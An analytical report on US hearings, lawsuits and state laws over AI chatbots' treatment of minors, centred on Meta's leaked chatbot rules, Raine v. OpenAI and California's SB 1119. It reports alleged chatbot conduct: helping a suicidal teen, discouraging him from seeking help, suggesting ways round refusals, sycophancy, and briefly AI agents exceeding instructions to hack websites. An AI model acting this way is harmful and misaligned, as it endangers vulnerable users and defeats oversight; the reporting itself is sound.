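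Welch's caution was sensible. The Senate had already voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care of minors, but the bill had died in the House. Five of the subcommittee's 11 members are not on the transcript's attendance list, so the agreement was only among those who came. Hawley and Blumenthal did follow up in October with the GUARD Act, a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

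Durbin recalled his early battles with the tobacco companies and told the parents that even the toughest industry could be beaten. Garcia mentioned tobacco along with seat belts and unsafe toys, and Doe also spoke of seat belts. Carmakers that fit seat belts stay in business and in good standing, and the witnesses mostly asked for that ordinary kind of regulation, even when the senators' language about the companies was much harsher.

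### From a failed product to a company's decision

The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex with underage users. Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to Meta that month, and many of the attorneys general wrote in May. At the hearing, Blackburn read out the reply of an unnamed Meta spokesman, who had called this kind of use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical".

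That defence fails against the company's own written examples, though it is reasonable against a test, because a determined tester can lead a chatbot into saying things its makers never intended. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, made a similar distinction in his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). He said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is another matter when "people running a company" adopt guidelines that authorize such behaviour.

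The accusation thus changed from a product failure to a company decision. To investigate a decision, the Senate needs names and dates more than engineers' explanations of what went wrong, which is why Hawley asked for the decision trail. A promise of better safeguards is also less credible when it comes from the people who approved the old rules. In another U.S. Senate letter, Edward Markey treated Meta's failure to revise the passages until Reuters exposed them as evidence that it had no regard for child safety. That goes too far, since Meta's document also set some limits to protect children, but the delay is hard to excuse.

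FTC Commissioner Meador combined the two accounts in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025). He cited Meta's guidance, then supported the study on the ground that even experts often cannot explain why frontier AI models produce a given reply. Both accounts can be true of the same chatbot, but investigators have less need for a technical explanation when a written standard permits the reply.

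The leaked document does not show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children, or that any child came to harm. The hearing did not show this either, because all three families had complained about Character.AI or ChatGPT. Hawley displayed Meta's rules and asked Garcia and Doe to agree that, although theirs was a different company, it was "the same policy". Garcia agreed, but nobody had produced a Character.AI document with such a rule. Torney did have evidence about Meta. In tests using accounts set up as 14-year-olds, only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide led to appropriate help. He said that policies like Meta's explained his findings, but most of the findings he described concerned self-harm and eating disorders, which the published rules on romance do not explain.

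Written rules might help a company argue in court that its chatbot's output is speech. The judge in Garcia's case doubted that words produced by a language model were speech. A company has a better argument that the output reflects human judgment if it can show that its staff chose what the chatbot may express, though few companies would want to use this document as evidence.

Meta's standards and R.J. Reynolds' internal papers are evidence of different things. The Reynolds papers concerned recruiting customers, some as young as 14, and critics had to connect memos from the 1970s with a cartoon from the late 1980s. Meta's standards set limits on what its chatbots could say to children who were already using them. Those chatbots were in service at the time, so critics had no gap of years to explain. The standards also used the word "child", so critics did not have to argue over whether "younger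 adult" meant a teenager.

The Reynolds papers, however, are much stronger evidence of motive than Meta's standards, whose published passages contain no sales forecast and no plan to attract young users. Hawley told the hearing that the motive was profit, and cited two Meta whistleblowers who had testified the week before that the company pursued engagement. Online Journalism Awards' *Meta’s Secrets to Success*, an award entry for the Reuters reporting, adds that safety staff had warned about sexualized chatbots and that Zuckerberg overruled them. If true, this is evidence that Meta knew of the risk, which the rules alone do not provide. The entry also misquotes the rule as "romantic or sexual", which blurs a distinction made in Meta's document.

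### What the inquiries had produced by late 2026

The quickest result was Meta's promise, by late August 2025, to train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have inappropriate conversations with them. The chatbots would direct teenagers to expert resources instead, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*. Meta made this promise before the FTC's orders and the hearing, so the Reuters report and the first official reactions to it prompted the change. Six weeks after the hearing, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors, but by then it was also facing several lawsuits.

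Two days after the hearing, Hawley expanded his investigation, demanding documents from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta by October 17, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Meta handed over some material, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from its study of the seven companies.

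The letter from the attorneys general had no legal force, but some of its signatories later sued AI companies. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Iowa's joined the October case against OpenAI. Meta's settlement in August 2026 concerned social media.

The FTC opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The investigation followed incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Anthropic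 was not among the seven companies in the study of children, and the FTC has not announced any connection between the two inquiries.

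## OpenAI from the Raine lawsuit to the suits by state attorneys general

Matthew Raine and his wife, Maria, sued OpenAI three weeks before he testified to the Senate. Their son Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. He died in April 2025, aged 16.

Sewell Setzer had gone to Character.AI to talk to fictional characters, but Adam was using a general assistant, which complicates both the accusation and any remedy. Character.AI could end open-ended chats for minors and still offer them videos and stories. If OpenAI ended such chats, it would cut minors off from a tool that more than half of American teenagers use, many of them for homework. OpenAI is also a frontier developer, and GPT-4o, the model Adam used, was its main general-purpose model at the time. Adults and businesses used it as well as teenagers, so retraining it to respond differently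 to distress could change it for all of them.

### What the Raines alleged

The Raines filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. They accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other things. They blamed features that make ChatGPT feel like a friend. It remembered what Adam had told it, answered with apparent sympathy, tended to agree with him and encouraged him to keep talking.

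They also alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing in the spring of 2024, cutting months of work to one week so that it could launch a day before Google's rival model. The Florida Attorney General's Office repeats this allegation in its *Complaint* (2026) and quotes the team responsible as admitting that the process was "squeezed". But that team evaluates catastrophic risks, and even a full programme of such tests might have missed how the model would treat a distressed teenager over several months. The haste is therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than of the cause of Adam's death.

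The most serious allegations concern ChatGPT's replies. According to Florida's retelling of the Raine complaint, ChatGPT told Adam that it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings", wrote a suicide note for him and gave him practical help. When he said he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and offered their conversation as the first place where someone "actually sees you". If the quotation fairly represents the whole exchange, ChatGPT discouraged a boy from seeking help when he was considering it.

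The Raines counted 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, about six times as many as Adam did. That number is hard to interpret, because a reply urging him to call a crisis line could mention suicide. Their claim that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm is more damaging, because it suggests that the software detected the danger while the conversations continued. An automatic flag does not mean that anyone at OpenAI read the messages.

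In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed its self-harm rules before Adam died, so that the model would continue conversations about self-harm instead of refusing. Refusing outright also carries risks for a distressed child, but continuing is much harder to defend if the chatbot then helps the child plan a suicide.

### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI answered in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT, had ignored repeated advice to get help and had been suicidal long before he used it.

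OpenAI's argument about misuse relies on its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The argument has some merit under contract law, but product liability usually depends on whether the company could have foreseen the use, and a teenager confiding in a sympathetic chatbot was easy to foresee. The Raines also alleged that ChatGPT had suggested how Adam could avoid its refusals. California juries can divide the blame between the parties, so misuse might reduce the damages without defeating the claim.

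OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This is important evidence that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him, but it also means that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a crisis. A referral does little good if the next reply provides what the user asked for. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI had conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It filed the chat transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check where in the conversations the referrals came or what followed them.

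OpenAI said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years and had told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him without getting help. If so, he might have died even without ChatGPT. His history does not settle the question of causation, though, because safeguards against suicide exist mainly for people who are already at risk. A jury would still have to decide whether ChatGPT's replies contributed to his death, and the exchange about leaving a sign is probably the Raines' best evidence that they did.

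### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from account details and patterns of use. Users classified as minors get the stricter version, and adults who are misclassified can prove their age.

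Parental controls work only if a parent knows that the child uses ChatGPT and the child agrees to link accounts. A teenager hiding suicidal thoughts from the family, as Adam was, may be the least likely to agree. Age prediction doesn't depend on parents, but it will misjudge some users' ages, and it requires the company to examine how children behave.

Florida objected that OpenAI did not require minors to link their accounts, that alerts went out only in "limited situations" and that parents could not see what a child had told the program. The first two complaints are stronger than the third, because a teenager who knows that a parent can read every message may stop asking for help or move to another chatbot.

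In August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Common Sense Media found in October that some of these protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, one of the steps Matthew Raine had called for. It cited low use as a reason, so the withdrawal was not an admission that the model was unsafe.

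### From private suits to eleven states

Other families and users sued OpenAI after the Raines did. On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had represented Megan Garcia, and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against the company. Only one concerned a minor, a 17-year-old. The others involved adults who had died by suicide or who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions.

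California has coordinated many of the private suits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. This puts related cases from different courts before one judge, who can handle shared questions about evidence and law once. Unlike members of a class action, plaintiffs keep separate claims, and each must still prove what caused the injury in their case.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states sued on October 14, followed by Texas and Oregon. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the California proceeding and the October cases.

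| Proceeding | Court | Filed | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | San Francisco Superior Court | August 26, 2025 | OpenAI answered in November 2025 and denied liability |
| Coordinated private suits | California state court | 2025 and 2026 | Lawyers expected four suits filed on October 14, 2026, to join |
| *Doe v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action over children's data | Federal court, Northern District of California | October 13, 2026 | Complaint filed |
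| Florida | Circuit court, Highlands County | June 1, 2026 | Pending in October 2026 |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | A state court in each | October 14, 2026 | Complaints filed |
| Texas | District court, Collin County | October 23, 2026 | Petition filed |
| Oregon | Circuit court, Multnomah County | November 17, 2026 | Complaint filed |

The complaints contain allegations, and Florida was also conducting a criminal investigation when it sued, according to PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*. Neither the complaints nor the investigation is a finding of wrongdoing.

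The eleven states did not each investigate separately, so their number adds much less to the evidence than to the possible penalties. The eight that sued on October 14 used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints. A list of harms in the Texas attorney general's press release matches one in Florida's complaint almost word for word.

### What Florida alleged

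Florida's 83-page complaint has ten counts and names Altman personally as well as the company. It makes allegations about both minors and adults, which are worth separating because officials have presented these suits mainly as a defence of children.

| Subject | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances | OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers | It advertised ChatGPT as reliable for health, business and other tasks without mentioning errors |
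| Harm | Adam Raine's death, and tests in which researchers posed as teenagers | Suicides, shootings, delusions, bad medical and tax advice |
| Flattery | Teenagers become attached and may expect real friends never to disagree | A man came to believe that he had made a great mathematical discovery, and paid for a subscription to pursue it |
| Data | OpenAI collects information from children under 13 without a parent's consent | It gathers private details about health, money and relationships |

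Adam is the only child whose case the complaint describes at any length. Most of the other people in it are adults, including the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Sam Nelson, whom Florida calls a "Texas teen", was a 19-year-old college student who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a combination of drugs was safe. These cases may be just as serious, but they support a general charge that ChatGPT is dangerous more than a charge that it harms children.

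**Assurances to parents.** Florida's complaint opens with OpenAI's page for parents, which described the parental controls as "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. The state responds in its first numbered paragraph, "Not so." The slogan is too vague to disprove easily, since a company can build something with safety in mind and still build it badly. OpenAI's advertising to families that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default is easier to challenge, because a court can compare that promise with what the program does when a teenager uses it. The October complaints also challenge the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app.

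**Harm to minors.** Florida relies heavily on research here, and the studies it cites are uneven. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed, personal plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. This is direct evidence about the product, but it does not show how often real teenagers have such conversations. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, found that 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. His figure pools several chatbots, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT fails. In a Florida Atlantic University survey, 13% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had been exposed to suicidal messages, but that figure is not specific to ChatGPT either.

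Critics call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users sycophancy. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic in order to prolong conversations, which provide training data and sell subscriptions. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy, because "yes" is often the correct answer.

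OpenAI's own words are better evidence. In April 2025 it admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida uses this admission to explain the harm to Adam and others, but it concerned an update that OpenAI released about two weeks after Adam died and withdrew within days. The admission shows that OpenAI could make a model too flattering by mistake, but not that the version Adam used had the same fault or that OpenAI wanted it.

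The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to services whose operators actually know that a user is a child. Florida says that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, that anyone can start typing without an account, and that a child can register with a false date of birth. The state argues that violating COPPA is an unfair practice under Florida law, rather than enforcing COPPA directly.

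This claim is easier to bring than one about a death because it does not require proof that a conversation injured anyone. The difficulty is proving what OpenAI knew. Florida points to widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT, but knowing that some users are under 13 is different from knowing that a particular user is. Age prediction could weaken OpenAI's position, since a company that estimates its users' ages will find it harder to say it did not know a user was under 13. The claim would not have covered Adam, who was too old for COPPA's protection.

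According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, and from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. Neither order would bar teenagers from using ChatGPT.

### The eight states, Texas and Oregon

The eight states made much the same case under their own consumer protection laws. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states also alleged that OpenAI had created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. A public nuisance claim treats the harm as an injury to the community, so a state can seek a remedy without suing on behalf of one victim. Arkansas and Montana also accused OpenAI of unlawfully collecting data from children and teenagers. The states also discuss rogue AI agents in their suits, and Iowa brings a separate count about them.

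Texas asked for the most drastic protection for children, an order barring all minors from ChatGPT. It also wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The state is suing under its general law on deceptive trade and a state law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the petition, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

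Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Elon Musk, whose company makes a rival chatbot, Grok. Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action against Musk, although Grok had been criticized for letting users make sexual deepfakes, including of children. This is a reason to doubt that Texas chose to sue OpenAI only because of the danger to minors, though it doesn't affect whether the allegations are true.

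Oregon's suit is narrower and more up to date. Attorney General Dan Rayfield announced it as part of a "Keeping Kids Safe" initiative and is seeking $2.035 billion (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). He acknowledged that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the case. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of often failing to confirm parental consent for users aged 13 to 17.

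Oregon's complaint also targets ChatGPT for Teens itself, alleging that young users can easily bypass its safeguards and that it did not alert parents when a teenager asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Fortune points out that the evidence in the October suits may all date from before the teen version came out, a gap that Oregon's allegations fill. Earlier failures can still justify penalties, but a court deciding whether to order changes will want to know what the product does now.

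### Benefits and imperfection

OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, can also argue that ChatGPT helps far more people than it hurts. The benefits are real, and they count in law because Florida has to show that the injuries outweigh them to prove an unfair practice. This defence works well against the Texas request to block all minors, which would take homework help from teenagers who have come to no harm. It is much weaker against a demand that ChatGPT refuse to help with a suicide plan, because other users would lose almost nothing.

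According to Stanciuc, OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Perfection would indeed be an unreasonable standard. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT failed only 1% of them, it would fail about 12,000 people a week.

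The same figures show why OpenAI cannot treat such failures as freak events. The company also reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so failures in ordinary use should be rarer. But such a large improvement within months suggests that a safer product was possible, which a plaintiff in a design case usually has to show. The defence is also an awkward answer to the charge of deception, because a company that knows its safeguards sometimes fail has to be careful about telling parents that its product is safe.

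## State chatbot laws in California and New York

The states that sued OpenAI relied mostly on general consumer protection laws, which leave a court to decide afterwards whether a company acted unfairly or deceptively. Legislators in California and New York instead set rules for companies in advance. They disagreed mainly over whether to make companies handle young users more carefully or to ban some kinds of chatbot for minors.

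### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. The table lists the duties it imposes, based on the official text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

| What the operator must do | Which users it protects |
|---|---|
| Say clearly that the chatbot is not human | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Keep and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | Everyone |
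| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Everyone |
| Say that the user is talking to an AI, even if nobody would be misled | Known minors |
| Remind the user to take a break at least every three hours | Known minors |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the user to engage in sexual conduct | Known minors |
| Report crisis referrals and protocols to the state every year from July 2027 | Everyone, through published figures |

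An injured user can ask for a court order and legal fees as well as damages.

Most of these duties are procedural. A company must have a protocol for preventing harmful replies, but it could follow the protocol and still fail to protect a particular child. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help, so a law requiring referrals might have changed little in his case. The reminders are also infrequent. If Megan Garcia's lawyers were right that people spent an average of two hours a day on Character.AI, many children would never see one. The rule on sexual content does not clearly cover the kind of written role-play Sewell Setzer took part in.

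Late amendments weakened the bill by replacing outside audits with self-reporting, dropping the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors, and exempting smart speakers and video games, after which some supporters withdrew, according to the California Legislature's analysis. TechNet, a technology trade group, later wrote that legislators had removed the audits after companies explained the cost and the risk to confidential information.

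### The bill Newsom vetoed

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and sponsored by Common Sense Media. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit conversation. Newsom called such conversations abhorrent but said the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. He promised to work on another bill in 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

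The word "capable" gives his objection some force. A determined user can lead almost any general-purpose chatbot into saying something its maker tried to prevent, so few companies could promise that theirs was incapable of it. The safest way to comply would have been to exclude minors, as Character.AI decided to do later that month. Bauer-Kahan has compared chatbots to cribs and car seats, which companies must make safe before children use them. But chatbot companies have no equivalent of the fixed standard used to test car seats, because no test covers every conversation a teenager might start.

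### The ballot measure

Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the governor by proposing a ballot initiative for California's voters to decide, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two organisations had combined their proposals as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would have required age assurance and parental controls, banned advertising aimed at children, and stopped chatbots from simulating romance with them or making them emotionally dependent. The alliance was a surprise because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports.

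A coalition of child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations attacked the measure and how it came about. Their open letter of March 18 was headed "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. The process mattered because California's legislators generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure itself allows it, so a company that helped to draft one could influence the rules for years.

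Business groups also preferred the ordinary legislative process. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter to state senators, praised the legislature as the place where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold, and legislators used its framework as the starting point for a new bill.

### Adam's Law

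The new bill, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, as one of 13 bills on children's online safety. Adam's parents and OpenAI, who are opponents in court, both supported it. Its main duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the official summary. The bill deletes SB 243's separate rules for known minors.

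The California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's three authors, lists what companies will have to do:

- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and submit to independent audits;
- tell a parent about a credible threat of imminent self-harm;
- limit a child's time, notifications and the chatbot's memory by default, with only a parent able to change the settings;
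- take reasonable measures against harmful replies, including encouragement of self-harm, romantic role-play, excessive flattery and attempts to isolate a child from family and friends.

The phrase "reasonable measures" in SB 1119 is a compromise between the two 2025 bills, SB 243 and AB 1064. SB 1119 covers much of the conduct that AB 1064 listed, but a company that has taken sensible precautions does not break the law merely because its chatbot could still produce such conduct. Unlike SB 243, SB 1119 also covers romantic conversation in text.

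Legislators weakened the bill shortly before the vote. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that amendments made three days beforehand narrowed when families could sue. According to the bill authors' summary, families can sue over crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings and harmful replies. That seems to leave missed audits and risk assessments to public prosecutors. The June draft would have sent every audit report to the attorney general. Under the final version, the attorney general can obtain a report only for cause, and it stays confidential.

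Sam Altman reportedly tried to lobby Newsom before the vote. Gizmodo said it was unclear whether Altman had influenced the amendments, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week.

OpenAI was open about wanting to preserve ChatGPT's memory feature. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) praised legislators for trying to protect responsible uses of memory, which she said helps the program notice worrying patterns and support longer school projects. The June draft would have switched memory off for children unless a parent agreed, and the bill's authors say the final law still limits it. Adam's parents had blamed the same feature for making ChatGPT feel like a friend. Both descriptions may be right, because remembering a child's earlier distress can help the program recognise a crisis but can also deepen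 the child's attachment to it.

### New York's ban on companion features

New York already had rules on crisis referrals, but its new bill, S 9051, came much closer to the approach Newsom had rejected. According to the New York State Senate, Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media. Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The Assembly passed it 137 to 0 and the Senate 60 to 0, with final passage on June 5, 2026.

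Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and prohibits them when a companion chatbot interacts with anyone under 18. For instance, the chatbot may not pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or hold lewd conversations. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on the bill before it passed, also lists features that simulate companionship through personification and emotional engagement.

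The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Levy says penalties could also include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data.

| Measure | Outcome | Main rule for minors | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Signed October 13, 2025 | Notices, reminders and a self-harm protocol | January 2026 |
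| California AB 1064 | Vetoed October 13, 2025 | No companion chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Never |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 10, 2026 | Risk assessments, audits, parental defaults and reasonable measures against harmful replies | July 1, 2027 |
| New York S 9051 | Signed October 28, 2026 | No companion chatbot with any of a dozen listed features | January 1, 2027 |

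Some news outlets called S 9051 a ban on companion chatbots for children. It is nearly that for an app like Character.AI, whose characters lose most of their purpose if they may not simulate companionship. A company with a general assistant could comply by giving teenagers a more impersonal version. The effect on ChatGPT would depend on how broadly the attorney general and the courts read the definitions.

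### Who writes the bills

Other states also considered bills on chatbots. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, counted nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots by August 2026. Far fewer became law. Four had been enacted while about half of the state legislatures were still in session, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers weigh how best to safeguard kids on chatbots*. The later laws in California and New York bring the year's total to at least six.

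Technology companies helped to write some of the bills. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that Google was helping to draft state rules while pushing for loopholes, and that companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Google had been a defendant in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, which it agreed in January to settle.

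Small differences in wording can change which children a bill covers. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares similar bills in several states. Hawaii's applied its disclosure rules for children only when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only account holders. A 14-year-old who used a chatbot without an account could therefore fall outside the Arizona rules, even if the company had good reason to suspect the user's age. One critic called such provisions a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to Hawaii's provision, but on different grounds.

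The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, said that these companies had "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in state after state. It dismissed Colorado's law, HB 1263, as "Big Tech's chatbot bill", but Ambrose notes that the law does prohibit giving users points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, a technique also used in gambling.

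Companies have legitimate reasons to take part. They know better than legislators what their systems can detect, and a badly drafted rule may be impossible to follow. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that a ban on attempting to "diagnose or treat" a child could prohibit ordinary, well-meant replies. TechNet complained that SB 1119 would overlap with SB 243, leaving companies with two crisis protocols for the same conversation. Legislators partly addressed that complaint by deleting the older rules for minors.

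TechNet also argued that California should first find out whether SB 243 worked, because companies would not report any results until July 2027. Those reports will mostly count crisis referrals, though, and a high count could mean either that the safeguards work well or that many users are in distress.

The critics' suspicion is still reasonable, because a company can benefit from rules that it already meets and its competitors do not. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens shortly before it endorsed SB 1119, and much of what the law requires resembles what that product offers. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said annual risk assessments and audits would cost small companies disproportionately more. Cigarette makers' youth campaigns attracted similar suspicion, but OpenAI accepted independent audits and limits on its own product. If OpenAI's influence narrowed the families'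 right to sue, that is easier to criticise than its support for stronger protection.

### Objections to bans and age checks

Ambrose's case against bans is strongest on mental health. One study found that one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice, and more than half of rural America is short of mental-health professionals. A lonely teenager may also want to talk when nobody else is awake. These are good arguments for access to a safe chatbot, but weaker ones for access to the chatbots now on sale, since Adam Raine and Juliana Peralta both confided in chatbots that failed to get them help. Ambrose accepts that companies should have protocols for conversations about suicide.

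Ambrose also thinks that legislators confuse companions with general assistants, which aren't designed to simulate a relationship. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of New York's bill, warned that it would cover educational and research tools and effectively cut minors off from essential technology. The distinction is useful for a shopping assistant but much less so for ChatGPT, because a law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered Adam's case.

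Any rule that treats minors differently requires companies to find out which users are minors. Users can easily lie when asked their age. Checking identity documents is more accurate, but it invades the privacy of adults as well as minors, and some adults have no identity documents. Ambrose would instead let parents set a "child flag" on a device, which would tell apps and websites that the user is underage.

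California's system is fairly close to that proposal. Under AB 1043, a separate law that SB 1119 relies on, a parent can set up a child's device to send apps an age bracket without identifying the child. But this depends on the parent setting the right age, and a teenager may borrow another device. New York requires more of the companies, which must offer several methods of checking age. At least one must work without a government ID, and companies must delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These two rules address the fear that companies will build up files of identity documents, but adults still have to prove that they are adults.

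Civil-liberties groups worry more about access to information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the social media law barring "addictive" features for users under 16, which Newsom signed with SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the group argued the definition was so broad that the law would in effect ban social media for those users. Ambrose similarly argues that chatbot bills with vague duties to prevent harm may lead companies to block useful discussion of suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. A list of specific prohibited replies reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a cautious company may still block replies similar to the prohibited ones.

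Flattery was the hardest term to define. The June draft of SB 1119 barred replies that were "excessively sycophantic", and business groups called the standard subjective. The committee's analysis cited research by Stanford computer scientists, who found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Researchers can therefore measure sycophancy across many replies, but a company still has to decide whether a particular compliment to a child is excessive.

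The committee thought the First Amendment would allow the law. It quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that an AI "operating on its own" can be stopped, and noted that SB 1119 mostly covers things an adult could get into legal trouble for saying to a child. Bauer-Kahan, a co-author of the bill, chairs the committee, so its analysis is not neutral. Sunstein also warned that restricting an AI's speech might violate people's rights, and the judge in Garcia's case let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech.

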